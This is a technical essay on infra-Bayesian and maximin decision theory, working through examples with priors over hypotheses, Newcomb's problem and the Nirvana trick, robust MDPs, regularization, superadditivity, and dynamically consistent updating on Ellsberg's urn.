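The agent assumes the worst about whatever a hypothesis leaves open, but it averages over the hypotheses. If every hypothesis gives each policy a single distribution, there is nothing to minimize over, and the formula reduces to Bayesian expected reward. If there is only one hypothesis, the formula reduces to the maximin rule. Aryal and colleagues checked the Bayesian case in four two-lever problems with fixed probabilities, and their agent behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian one.

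The two-action problem from the first section shows the effect of the prior. Action A yields a reward of 1 with probability θ and otherwise 0, and action B always yields 0.4. One hypothesis is that θ is 0.8, and the other is only that θ lies in [0.2, 0.8].

| Agent's belief | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | A |
| θ in [0.2, 0.8] | 0.2 | 0.4 | B |
| Weight ½ on each | ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.5 | 0.4 | A |

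An agent that gives the precise hypothesis weight w values A at 0.2 + 0.6w, so it chooses A whenever w is above 1/3. At w = ½, it values A at 0.5. This is still more cautious than a Bayesian who spreads the other half of its belief evenly over the interval, and who would value A at ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.65.

A weighted collection of hypotheses is also equivalent to a single larger hypothesis. Nature's choice within one hypothesis doesn't restrict its choice within another, so the separate minima add up to one minimum over all mixtures Σ ζᵢμᵢ, with each μᵢ from Λᵢ(π). In the example, these mixtures cover the values of θ from 0.5 to 0.8. The agent with the prior is therefore still a maximin agent, but nature can't shift weight from one hypothesis to another.

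An infra-Bayesian agent can have probabilities for its hypotheses but not for what they leave open. One way to get these probabilities is to start with a Bayesian prior that favours simple descriptions of the world. Most of these descriptions take too much computation to use, so the agent replaces each one with a manageable hypothesis that keeps only some of its regularities, and gives the hypothesis the same weight. Even if the true description is far too complex for the agent, one of the hypotheses may still capture one of its regularities. This procedure doesn't settle how much detail to keep. The agent could also use a credal set of priors instead of a single one, but then somebody has to choose that set.

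### Does the worst case take over?

Readers of the original posts objected that nobody should choose a policy by looking at the worst case. One pointed out that he might die of a stroke in the next few seconds, but he doesn't choose his policies by how well they do if that happens. Another imagined a gambler choosing between slot machines in a room that a meteor might hit at any moment. The gambler would like to ignore the meteor and think about the machines.

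The maximin rule ranks policies by their worst-case expected reward, rather than by their worst possible outcome. If a hypothesis limits the chance of a stroke to one in a million, then a stroke can lower a policy's value under that hypothesis by at most a millionth of the range of possible rewards. The agent has to guard against a likely stroke only under hypotheses that set no such limit, and the prior determines how much those hypotheses count. One critic predicted that the agent would blow up a physics laboratory because some particle it didn't understand might be hostile. The critic overlooked that the agent's hypotheses and prior give it some knowledge from the start.

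The other part of the answer concerns hypotheses under which every policy does equally badly. Suppose the gambler gives a weight of 0.95 to the hypothesis that the slot machines work normally, and 0.05 to the hypothesis that anything might happen, including a meteor. If a meteor would reduce every policy's reward to 0, the value of a policy is

0.95 × (its value if the machines work normally) + 0.05 × 0

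The second term is the same for every policy, so it does not affect the choice. A hypothesis under which everything goes very well whatever the agent does would not affect it either.

Both answers depend on the disaster having its own hypothesis. If a single hypothesis allows both the normal machines and the meteor, every policy has a worst case of 0 and the gambler has no reason to prefer one machine to another. The problem is worse if some action is still worth something when a meteor is coming. One reader suggested that the gambler would then spend its time saying goodbye. Suppose playing the best machine is worth 0.7 normally and 0 if the meteor strikes, while saying goodbye is worth 0.1 either way. Saying goodbye then has the better worst case. The gambler could also call home briefly before playing, which would reduce its normal reward very little.

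| Policy | No meteor | Meteor | One hypothesis that allows both | Weights 0.95 and 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.665 |
| Say goodbye | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.100 |
| Call, then play | 0.698 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.667 |

In the last column, the first hypothesis excludes the meteor and the second leaves open whether it will strike. An agent with only one hypothesis says goodbye. An agent with the prior calls home and then plays, and it prefers playing to saying goodbye as long as the weight on the second hypothesis is below 6/7. The objection therefore holds against plain maximin over a very broad set, but not against an infra-Bayesian agent with a reasonable prior.

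The drawback of this reply is that the agent with the prior behaves just like a Bayesian who thinks the meteor has a 5% chance of striking. The agent may have chosen that weight to represent the limits of its understanding, and a reasonable estimate of the risk would be far lower. It will therefore take more precautions than the actual risk justifies, unless much of the weight goes to hypotheses that limit this risk. The same applies to any disaster that some policies would make less severe. For example, an agent might consider a hypothesis under which the possible harm to it grows with the amount of energy available nearby. If that hypothesis is true, burning off the energy would protect it. Whether the agent does so depends on the hypothesis's weight and on how much it needs the energy for other things, though it could also wait for signs of trouble before burning any.

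Aryal and colleagues measured how much reward an agent loses when a single hypothesis includes a possible disaster. In their experiment, one of two levers gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent didn't know which was which. In a risky world, the better lever also had a small chance of a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had a prior over which lever was better but assigned no probability to the world being risky. They compared it with Bayesian agents that did.

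When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right probability. Both had a median regret of 9.6, where regret is the expected reward lost compared with an agent that knows which world it is in. A Bayesian agent that assumed only 1% of worlds were risky had a median regret of about 610. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the median regret was 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the right probability and 39.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. Each pull of the worse lever in a safe world loses 0.4, so this regret corresponds to 1 bad pull for the Bayesian agent and 99 for the infra-Bayesian agent.

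The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the better lever because a risky world was always possible and its belief didn't make such a world unlikely. If it had given the safe and risky worlds separate weights, it would have been one of the Bayesian agents. An infra-Bayesian agent's caution therefore depends largely on which uncertainties its designer expresses as weights and which as sets, and the maximin rule doesn't determine that choice.

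### Newcomb's problem and the Nirvana trick

Kosoy and Appel also wanted to handle environments that respond to the agent's policy, not just its actions. The standard example is Newcomb's problem. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing a small prize. A predictor has already put a large prize in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. On AXRP, Kosoy said that infra-Bayesianism solves a large class of such problems in a fully mathematical way, which earlier proposals such as updateless decision theory had not done.

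An ordinary environment responds only to actions, so Diffractor puts two environments in the set, one for each prediction, and lets nature choose between them. By itself, this gives the wrong answer. If the large prize is worth 10 and the small one is worth 1, taking one box has a worst case of 0 and taking both has a worst case of 1, so the maximin agent takes both. To prevent this, the theory adds an observation called Nirvana, which *Belief functions and decision theory* defines as ending the history and counting as infinite reward. The agent receives it whenever its action contradicts the prediction.

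| Policy | Predicted to take one box | Predicted to take both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 10 | Nirvana | 10 |
| Take both | Nirvana | 1 | 1 |

Nature therefore never picks an environment with a wrong prediction. The agent can then compare its policies as if the predictor were always right, and it takes one box. Infinite reward is also one reason the theory excludes randomized policies. An agent that tossed a coin to decide would have a 50% chance of contradicting the prediction, whichever it was, so its expected reward would be infinite.

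*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, part of Gelb's series, uses a later version that avoids infinite rewards. When an action contradicts the prediction, the history stops and its probability is dropped from the total. With rewards scaled from 0 to 1, the missing probability counts as if it had earned a reward of 1. This is the same as adding the missing probability to b in the pair (m, b), so the later version needs no special observation.

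A finite reward works only if the agent has a real chance of proving the predictor wrong. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the large box only if it expects that the agent would leave the small box on seeing the large one full. Nature can choose the prediction that the agent would take both, so that the large box is empty. The agent then never sees the large box full and can't contradict the prediction, so no policy guarantees more than the small prize. The agent therefore has no reason to adopt a policy of leaving the small box when the large one is full, although that policy would win the large prize with a real predictor.

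The difficulty disappears in the long run if the game repeats and the predictor sometimes fills the box by mistake. With a 1% chance of a mistake per round, an agent that nature keeps mispredicting has about a 0.7% chance of going 500 rounds without seeing a full box. When the agent sees one, it leaves the small box and proves the prediction wrong. With enough rounds, nature does better to predict correctly.

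Aryal and colleagues tested their agent on the original problem with an imperfect predictor and the same prizes of 10 and 1. The agent took one box when the predictor was right more than 55% of the time and both boxes when the predictor was right less often, which is the best policy in each case. But they had told the agent the predictor's accuracy and how its predictions depend on the agent's policy. The test therefore shows that the agent can calculate the best policy from a correct description of the problem, but not that it can learn such a description.

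With the Nirvana trick, a set of environments represents a reliable predictor only if the reward for proving the predictor wrong is high enough. The set still contains environments with wrong predictions, and nature avoids them only because they are good for the agent. If Nirvana were worth 20 and both prizes were 100 times larger, either policy would have a worst case of 20, and the agent would no longer have a reason to take one box. If Nirvana were worth minus infinity, nature would always choose a wrong prediction and every policy would be equally bad.

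## Why the worst-case model changes with the reward

A Bayesian agent can use the same predictive distribution to compute the expected value of any reward function. A maximin agent's credal set doesn't depend on the rewards either, but changing the reward function can change which member of the set is the worst.

The earlier choice between two actions shows this. Action A yields x with probability θ, which lies in [0.2, 0.8], and y otherwise. Action B always yields z. Reward function r₁ gives 1 for x and 0 for y, r₂ gives 0 for x and 1 for y, and both give 0.4 for z.

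| Reward function | Expected reward of A | Worst θ | Lower expectation of A | Maximin choice | A Bayesian takes B only if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | θ | 0.2 | 0.2 | B | θ ≤ 0.4 |
| r₂ | 1 − θ | 0.8 | 0.2 | B | θ ≥ 0.6 |

For the Bayesian, θ is the average of its belief. No single θ meets both conditions in the last column, so no Bayesian with a fixed belief makes both choices. The maximin agent acts as if x were unlikely when it wants x and likely when it wants y.

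Many changes to the reward function do not change the worst-case model. Whenever x is worth more than y, the worst θ is 0.2, however large the gap. The machine that might break down has the same worst breakdown probability under every reward function that makes a running machine worth more than a broken one. In these examples, the worst-case model changes only if the reward function reverses which outcome is better.

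### Reversing the worst transition

In the earlier backup example, swapping the values of the two next states also reversed the worst-case transition. The same happens with more states. Suppose nature may add an amount δ(s′) to each estimated probability. The amounts must add up to 0, and their squares may add up to at most β². Write V̄ for the plain average of the next-state values, and ‖V − V̄‖ for the square root of the sum of the squared differences from it. As long as no probability becomes negative, the worst choice is

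δ(s′) = −β (V(s′) − V̄) / ‖V − V̄‖

and it lowers the expected next-state value by β‖V − V̄‖. For example, take three next states with values 10, 4 and 1, so that V̄ = 5, and let β = 0.1. Nature changes their probabilities by about −0.077, +0.015 and +0.062. If a different reward function gives the states values of 0, 6 and 9, every difference from the average changes sign, and so does every δ.

*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes the worst case for rectangular sets that use other measures of the size of a change. There too, the worst-case transitions steer the agent away from high-reward states and towards low-reward ones. The changes follow the same pattern in every state, which comes from the values, and differ only in size. A new reward function can therefore alter the worst-case model in every state at once.

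An agent with two goals may face a different worst-case model for each. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two states, which can represent home and away. At home, the agent can stay or try to leave. If it tries to leave, it remains at home with an unknown probability p and otherwise goes away. Once away, it always returns one step later. One reward function gives 1 for each step at home, and the other gives 1 for each step away.

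Let γ = 0.9, let p lie in [0.2, 0.8], and suppose the agent starts at home and always tries to leave. The discounted number of steps at home is 1/(0.19 − 0.09p), which is lowest at p = 0.2, at about 5.81. Since the discounted steps at home and away add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10, the discounted number of steps away is lowest at p = 0.8, at about 1.53.

This causes a problem when one reward constrains the other. Suppose the agent wants as much time at home as it can guarantee, but must also guarantee at least 0.8 discounted steps away. In an ordinary MDP, one can replace the constraint with a bonus of λ for each step away, and for the right λ, some policy that maximizes the combined reward also solves the original problem. Ma and colleagues proved that this can fail in a robust MDP.

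In the example, an agent that tries to leave with probability q guarantees 10/(1 + 0.72q) steps at home and 1.8q/(1 + 0.18q) away. The best q is about 0.48, which just meets the constraint and guarantees 7.42 steps at home. But no value of λ leads to this policy if the agent maximizes the home guarantee plus λ times the away guarantee. If λ is below about 2.7, never leaving gives the highest total, and above that, always trying to leave does. The agent could do better by tossing a coin once at the start to decide between never leaving and always trying to leave. With the right odds, this guarantees 0.8 steps away and about 7.80 at home. The result of Ma and colleagues covers only policies that choose afresh at each step, and they cite a proof that the λ method works for a different class of policies.

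*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm for such problems. At each update, the algorithm estimates the model that is worst for the current policy's reward, improves the policy against that model, and then adjusts the policy to satisfy the constraint under every model in the set. It has to estimate the worst-case model again after each update because that model depends on the policy as well as the reward.

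### Why the values of separate rewards do not add up

If f and g are two reward functions, the lower expectation of their sum satisfies

L(f + g) ≥ L(f) + L(g)

Mathematicians call this property superadditivity. It holds because, under any distribution P in the credal set, the expected value of f is at least L(f) and that of g is at least L(g), so the expected value of f + g is at least L(f) + L(g). This includes the P that is worst for f + g, so L(f + g) is at least L(f) + L(g). The two are equal only if a single distribution is worst for both f and g.

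On Ellsberg's urn, the bets on black and on yellow each have a lower expectation of 0, but the bet on "black or yellow" has a lower expectation of 2/3. An agent that added the two separate values would value the combined bet at 0 and wrongly prefer the bet on red, which is worth 1/3. In the two-state example, a reward of 1 in both states is worth 10 under every model, but the worst cases for rewarding each state separately add up to only 7.34. The sum is always a valid lower bound, but it can rank policies in the wrong order. The sum is exact when one of the parts has the same expected value under every model, as the bet on red does.

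A Bayesian agent can evaluate a policy once for food and once for comfort, store both values, and later combine them in any proportions. A maximin agent that stores only the two lower expectations loses the information about which models produced them. It can keep the whole credal set and evaluate each new combination of rewards from scratch, but this requires more memory and computation.

Superadditivity need not make an agent's choices incoherent. The statistician Peter Walley developed a theory of lower previsions, in which L(f) is the highest price at which someone would buy a gamble f. *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness* (2014) states that these prices are coherent exactly when they are the lowest expected values over some closed convex set of probabilities. *Exchangeable lower previsions* (2009) explains that selling f for a price is the same as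 buying −f for minus that price, so the lowest price at which the person would sell f is −L(−f). For the bet on black, the highest buying price is 0 and the lowest selling price is 2/3, and the person would neither buy nor sell at prices between them.

One might look for a way of valuing rewards that allows for ambiguity and still lets the agent add. There is none, under two mild conditions. Suppose F gives a value to every reward function on a finite set of outcomes, and that

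1. F(f) ≥ F(g) whenever f never pays less than g,
2. F(1) = 1, where 1 is the reward function that always pays 1, and
3. F(f + g) = F(f) + F(g) for all f and g.

Then F is the expected value under a single probability distribution. Let p(ω) be the value of a bet that pays 1 if the outcome is ω and 0 otherwise. Additivity makes the bet that never pays worth 0, so condition 1 ensures that p(ω) is never negative. Additivity also makes two copies of a bet worth twice as much and half a copy worth half as much, and the same goes for every fraction. A multiple that is not a fraction lies between fractions as close to it as one likes, so condition 1 fixes its value too. Any f is a sum of such bets, with f(ω) copies of the bet on each ω. Therefore

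F(f) = Σ p(ω)f(ω)

and condition 2 makes the p(ω) add up to 1. *n-Monotone exact functionals* (2008) also covers infinite sets of outcomes, where the result is an expectation under a probability that need only be finitely additive.

Suppose one distribution in the credal set were worst for every reward function. It would be worst for both f and −f, and the worst distribution for −f is the best for f. The lowest and highest expected values of f would then be equal for every f, so the credal set would have only one member. A maximin agent can therefore remove the dependence on reward completely only by giving up ambiguity. It can still avoid the dependence over a limited range of rewards, such as those that are all higher for a running machine than for a broken one.

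### Least favourable beliefs

Although no single belief explains a maximin agent's choices under every reward function, one often explains its choices under a given reward function. Let U(π, β) be the expected reward of policy π when β gives the probability of each model. Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, apply the minimax theorem from game theory to obtain

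max over π of min over β of U(π, β) = min over β of max over π of U(π, β)

The left side is the best guarantee available to a maximin agent. On the right, nature first picks a belief, and a Bayesian agent then responds optimally. A belief that attains the minimum on the right is called a least favourable belief. The theorem holds for finitely many MDPs with finitely many states and actions, a fixed, finite number of steps, and a known reward function. The agent must be allowed to randomize and remember its history. Under these conditions, every maximin policy is also optimal for a Bayesian agent with a least favourable belief.

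In the choice between two actions, a Bayesian whose average θ is t gets the larger of t and 0.4 under r₁. This is lowest, at 0.4, when t is from 0.2 to 0.4. Under r₂, the Bayesian gets the larger of 1 − t and 0.4, which is lowest when t is from 0.6 to 0.8. The least favourable beliefs are exactly those under which a Bayesian would take B, and the ranges for r₁ and r₂ do not overlap.

A least favourable belief can also shift gradually with the size of the rewards. Suppose the first of two actions brings a prize with probability θ and the second brings a prize with probability 1 − θ, where θ is again in [0.2, 0.8]. If each prize is worth 1, the least favourable θ is 0.5. If the second prize is worth 3, a Bayesian gets the larger of θ and 3(1 − θ), which is lowest at θ = 0.75. The maximin agent now takes the first action three times in four, because its expected reward is then

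0.75θ + 0.25 × 3(1 − θ) = 0.75

whatever θ is. It takes the action with the smaller prize more often, since this is what makes its expected reward independent of θ.

As with s-rectangular sets, the converse fails, because a Bayesian who is certain that θ = 0.75 might always take the first action, which guarantees only 0.2. Kleine Buening and colleagues explain that several policies often tie under the least favourable belief, and that the maximin policy is a particular mixture of them.

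The equality depends on the agent being able to randomize. Suppose the example with two prizes worth 1 each has a third action that always gives a reward of 0.4. An agent that can't randomize takes the third action, since the other two guarantee only 0.2. But for every θ, either the first or the second action has an expected reward of at least 0.5, so no Bayesian belief justifies the agent's choice. This matters for infra-Bayesian agents, which follow deterministic policies. Kleine Buening and colleagues conjecture that the equality generally fails for deterministic policies, and they leave open whether it holds for infinite families of models.

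The worst belief for a Bayesian agent is the one that gives it the highest expected regret. In a numerical search for this belief, the agent chose repeatedly between levers with unknown probabilities of a reward. With two levers and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the worst belief about each lever was close to a Beta(0.8, 0.8) distribution, which puts slightly more weight on probabilities near 0 and 1 than a uniform distribution does. With a larger discount factor or more levers, the worst belief put less weight on these extremes. So changing only how much the agent values later rewards can change the worst belief.

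### Changes to the reward that leave the policy alone

Some changes to the reward function do not affect a maximin agent's policy. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number c multiplies every policy's expected reward by c under every model, so each policy's worst-case model and the ranking of policies stay the same. If c were negative, each policy's worst-case model would become its best-case model.

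Adding a constant c to the reward at every step also leaves the policy and the worst-case model unchanged if the process never ends, because it adds c/(1 − γ) to the discounted total of every policy under every model. If the process can end early, a positive c rewards the agent for prolonging it, and both the policy and the worst-case model may change.

Potential-based shaping is a less obvious case. The designer chooses a number Φ(s) for each state and adds

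γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. In the two-state example, let Φ be 0 at home and 5 away. Going away then earns an extra 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and returning one step later costs 5, which discounting reduces to 4.5 at the time of departure. The two cancel. In general, each state's Φ cancels in this way except that of the starting state s₀, so shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to every policy's total under every model, as long as Φ is bounded and the process does not end. A designer can use it to give an agent earlier feedback without making it plan for a different worst case.

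Infra-Bayesian agents are less predictable in this respect if their beliefs include unnormalized measures. The earlier agent, which has $0.50 and gives weight 3 to a bit being 0 and weight 1 to its being 1, bets $0.25 on 1. If someone gives it another $0.10 that it can't bet, the extra money counts three times as much if the bit is 0. The values of betting x are then 3(0.6 − x) if the bit is 0 and 0.6 + x if it is 1. The agent now bets $0.30, which makes them equal. If the weights come from an update, the constants b also depend on the reward function. Adding a constant to all rewards, including those on the branch that did not occur, then changes both values equally.

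### Uncertain transitions, uncertain rewards and regularization

Engineers often make reinforcement learning more stable with regularization, which subtracts a penalty from the agent's objective. A common version penalizes policies that nearly always take the same action. Such penalties take much less computation than a minimum over models, so it would be useful if both produced the same policies.

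They can do so when only the rewards are uncertain. Suppose nature may change the rewards of the actions in a state by amounts whose squares add up to at most α². If the agent takes action a with probability π(a), the worst change lowers its expected reward by α‖π‖, where ‖π‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities. This penalty is α for an agent that always takes the same action and α/2 for one that chooses evenly among four. It does not depend on the original rewards at all. Derman, Geist and Mannor published this equivalence in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021), along with a version for uncertain transitions. Changing a transition matters only if the next states differ in value, so in that version the penalty also depends on the values. For changes to the transitions of total size at most α, it is

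αγ‖V‖‖π‖

This formula contains ‖V‖ instead of the earlier ‖V − V̄‖ because the changes here do not have to add up to 0. Nature can in effect make some probability disappear, so adding a constant to all rewards can now affect the agent's policy. If the values are positive, a positive constant increases ‖V‖ and gives the agent more reason to randomize.

*Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to agents that learn from experience. In the paper's test on a 5 × 5 grid, the penalty method calculated one policy's worst-case values in 0.02 seconds, while a standard robust method took 54.8 seconds to get the same values. But the penalty method is guaranteed to converge only when the uncertainty is small. With 25 states, the total change to the transitions from a state must stay below about 0.022 for γ = 0.9 and about 0.002 for γ = 0.99.

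Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning is a popular form of regularization that adds a bonus for unpredictable actions. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved that it is equivalent to planning for the worst reward function in a certain set, which depends on the policy. For uncertain transitions, they proved only a lower bound on the worst case, and to get it the agent must train on a different reward. In a task with T steps, the new reward is

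(1/T) log r(s, a) + H(s′)

where H(s′) is the entropy of the next state, a measure of how unpredictable it is. The logarithm penalizes very low rewards heavily. The entropy term favours places where the outcome is already unpredictable, which should be harder for nature to exploit. Calculating it requires some knowledge of the transitions, unless they are equally unpredictable everywhere.

*State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ashlag, Koren and colleagues, 2025) later showed that a penalty that depends only on the policy and the estimated transitions can't fully replace a worst case over transitions. Suppose that subtracting such a penalty gave the worst-case reward over some set of models for every reward function. If every step gives the same reward, the total is the same under every model, so the penalty must be 0. Since the penalty doesn't depend on the reward,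 it must then be 0 for every reward function. An exact penalty for uncertainty about transitions must therefore depend on the reward, as the one from Derman, Geist and Mannor does.

An inexact penalty can still be useful. Ashlag and colleagues trained agents to cross an empty grid and then tested them with new obstacles. One group received a bonus for unpredictable actions. The other received a bonus for visiting many different states, plus some of the first bonus for stability. The second group did much better when a large wall blocked part of the grid. When small obstacles were scattered evenly, both bonuses helped, and the one for unpredictable actions alone did slightly better. Neither bonus accounts for which states matter for the reward, so how much it helps depends on whether the varied behaviour it encourages happens to suit the disturbance.

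Shafiei and colleagues compute the worst case directly, so they do not need a separate pessimistic reward. Their agent gives each action a penalty for ambiguity, based on the worst model in the KL ball, and chooses actions with higher penalties less often. The penalty depends on the losses the agent expects later, so it changes with the agent's goals and does not just measure how poorly the agent understands the action.

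*Roping in Uncertainty* (2024) extends the equivalence to games in which players are uncertain about the transitions. Each player's penalty depends on the policies and on that player's own future rewards, so two players with the same set of models but opposite interests may plan for opposite worst cases.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

The rewards an observer infers from an agent's choices depend on which decision rule the observer assumes. Suppose a ticket gives the holder a prize with probability θ in [0.2, 0.8], and the agent will pay up to $0.20 for the ticket. An observer who assumes that the agent is a Bayesian with an average θ of 0.5 concludes that the prize is worth $0.40 to the agent, while one who assumes the maximin rule concludes that it is worth $1.

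Further choices can show which assumption is wrong. Suppose a second ticket wins the same prize exactly when the first one loses. A maximin agent will also pay up to $0.20 for this ticket alone, but will pay $1 for the pair, since the pair is certain to win. The first observer, who thinks the agent values the prize at $0.40, would have to explain this by adding a reward the agent doesn't have, such as one for holding complete pairs of tickets.

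Choices under a single reward function may not reveal the difference. When the minimax theorem applies, an observer who doesn't know the agent's beliefs can always explain its policy by a least favourable belief. To rule out this explanation, the observer needs to see the agent pursue different rewards, such as r₁ and r₂, with the same information about the world.

A designer who sets the agent's rewards faces the same problem in reverse. Suppose a Bayesian values the prize at $1 and thinks θ is 0.5, so it would pay $0.50 for either ticket alone. To make a maximin agent pay the same, the designer would have to make the prize worth $2.50 to it. The agent would then also pay $2.50 for the pair, which the Bayesian values at $1.

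## Why updating needs the payoffs of events that did not happen

Rewards also affect how a maximin agent should respond to evidence. If a Bayesian agent plans the best action for every possible observation, then conditions on what it observes and works out the best action again, it gets the action it had planned. This property is called dynamic consistency. A maximin agent that updates its credal set in the obvious way can lose it.

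### Conditioning each distribution separately

The obvious way to update a set of distributions is to apply Bayes's rule to each one and keep all the results. Ellsberg's urn, from the earlier example, holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it is not yellow, the agent bets on red or black, and a correct bet pays 1. If it is yellow, the agent gets a fixed payoff that it knew before the draw.

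If yellow pays 0, the plan to bet on red has a lower expectation of 1/3 and the plan to bet on black has a lower expectation of 0, so red is the better plan. If yellow pays 1, the two plans amount to betting on "red or yellow" and on "black or yellow". Their lower expectations are then 1/3 and 2/3, so black is the better plan.

Now the agent learns that the ball is not yellow. If black had a probability of p before the news, red now has a probability of

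(1/3) / (1/3 + p)

which falls from 1 at p = 0 to 1/3 at p = 2/3. The lower expectation is 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so the agent bets on red. The payoff for yellow does not enter this calculation. If yellow would have paid 1, the agent abandons its plan, and it could have predicted before the draw that it would do so.

*Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) uses a version of this problem to show why the conflict is hard to avoid. Once the agent knows that the ball is not yellow, it faces the same two bets and payoffs, whatever yellow would have paid. An agent that considers only what can still happen must make the same choice in both cases, but the best plans differ. It must therefore give up the preferences of Ellsberg's subjects, dynamic consistency, or the practice of ignoring payoffs that can no longer occur.

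Separate conditioning gives up dynamic consistency. *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Pires, 2002) derives this rule from axioms, one of which is that preferences after an event don't depend on payoffs outside that event. Another rule, maximum-likelihood updating, keeps only the distributions that made the observation most likely and conditions them. On the urn, it keeps only p = 2/3, which makes black twice as likely as red. The agent then always bets on black, which is the wrong choice if yellow would have paid 0.

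### The infra-Bayesian update

Diffractor's first requirement for infra-Bayesian updating was dynamic consistency. Kosoy and Appel could not find a good update rule for plain sets of environments, which is one reason the theory uses pairs (m, b) of a measure and a constant.

Let L be the event that the agent observes. Write f for the payoffs if L happens and g for the payoffs if it doesn't, and let f★g be the reward function that combines them. As before, h gives the lowest value of a reward function. After observing L, the agent values f at

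[h(f★g) − h(0★g)] / [h(1★g) − h(0★g)]

Here 0★g has payoff 0 if L happens, and 1★g has payoff 1. The subtraction and division are the rescaling described earlier. They are the same for every f, so the rule is dynamically consistent, meaning that the agent ranks its options after the observation exactly as it ranked the corresponding plans beforehand.

In the urn example, L is "not yellow" and g is the payoff if the ball is yellow. If g = 0, then h(0★g) is 0 and h(1★g) is the lowest probability of "not yellow", which is 1/3. A bet on red is then worth (1/3)/(1/3) = 1, and a bet on black is worth 0. If g = 1, then h(0★g) is the lowest probability of yellow, which is 0, and h(1★g) is 1. The bet on red is then worth 1/3, and the bet on black is worth 2/3.

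| | Yellow pays 0: red, black | Yellow pays 1: red, black |
|---|---|---|
| Plan, before the draw | 1/3, 0 | 1/3, 2/3 |
| Separate conditioning | 1/3, 0 | 1/3, 0 |
| Maximum likelihood | 1/3, 2/3 | 1/3, 2/3 |
| Infra-Bayesian update | 1, 0 | 1/3, 2/3 |

For a payoff of t between 0 and 1, the infra-Bayesian values are 1/(1 + 2t) for red and 2t/(1 + 2t) for black, so the agent switches from red to black when t rises above ½.

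A Bayesian agent can ignore g because, with a single distribution, the rescaling removes g's contribution. With a set of distributions, the worst one for f★g may differ from the worst one for 0★g, so the payoffs from g need not cancel.

In the pairs, b carries these payoffs, as it did in the earlier example with two games. If yellow pays 1, the two extreme distributions become

p = 0: m gives 1/3 to red and 0 to black, and b = 2/3

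p = 2/3: m gives 1/3 to red and 2/3 to black, and b = 0

A bet on red is worth 1 under the first pair and 1/3 under the second. A bet on black is worth 2/3 under both. Without the 2/3 in b, the bet on black would be worth 0 under the first pair, and the agent would bet on red.

If yellow pays 0, both constants are 0, and the rescaling multiplies each m by 3. The measure for p = 2/3 then has a total weight of 3, and the one for p = 0 has a total weight of 1, because "not yellow" was three times as likely under p = 2/3. An agent that starts with an ordinary credal set can therefore end up with a model that has a weight of 3.

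Gilboa and Schmeidler published an equivalent rule in 1993, stated in terms of preferences between acts and without the pairs. The newer part of infra-Bayesianism is combining such beliefs with reinforcement learning.

The payoffs in g also affect how much weight the agent gives to each hypothesis in its prior. The update multiplies a hypothesis's weight by

h(1★g) − h(0★g)

calculated under that hypothesis, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. For a single distribution this factor is the probability of L, so the rule reduces to Bayes's rule. In general, it measures how much the agent still has at stake. Suppose the agent gives a weight of ½ to the hypothesis that p may be anything in [0, 2/3] and ½ to the hypothesis that p is exactly 1/3. If yellow pays 0, the factors are 1/3 and 2/3, so "not yellow" lowers the weight of the vague hypothesis to 1/3. If yellow pays 1, the factors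 are 1 and 2/3, and the same news raises its weight to 3/5.

If the factor is 0, the worst-case value is the same whether the agent gets 0 or 1 after L. The update is then undefined if the hypothesis is the only one, just as Bayes's rule is undefined after an event of probability zero. If the prior includes other hypotheses, it drops out.

Hanany and Klibanoff found a different way to keep plans consistent. Their agent still has a set of ordinary probability distributions after the update, but it applies Bayes's rule to only some of its original ones, and which ones depends on the choice it faces. They add a third option to show that the agent can't always use the same updated set. On Ellsberg's urn, this option could pay 0.6 whenever the ball is not yellow. Red is still the best plan if yellow pays 0, and black is still the best plan if yellow pays 1. To choose red over the sure 0.6 after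 learning that the ball is not yellow, the agent needs a set in which red's probability is always at least 0.6. To choose black, it needs a set in which red's probability is never above 0.4. It could keep the distributions with p up to 2/9 in the first case and those with p from ½ upwards in the second, but no single set works for both. With separate conditioning, the agent abandons the best plan even if yellow pays 0, because it values red at only 1/3 and takes the sure 0.6.

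### When the adversary chooses

Grünwald and Halpern (2011), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, argue that separate conditioning and advance planning solve different problems. They describe a game between the agent and a bookie who picks a distribution from the set and gains whatever the agent loses. If the bookie picks before the observation, the best plan made in advance is right both before and after the agent sees it. If the bookie picks after seeing the observation, separate conditioning is right both before and after. The agent seems inconsistent only if it plans for one game and then plays the other.

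The urn example fits the first version because the balls are in the urn before anyone draws. An agent that conditions each distribution separately acts as if someone could change the mix of black and yellow balls after learning that the drawn ball is not yellow. Grünwald and Halpern acknowledge that in most real problems there is no bookie, and the agent just doesn't know which distribution is right. The timing still matters for deciding what the agent should guard against.

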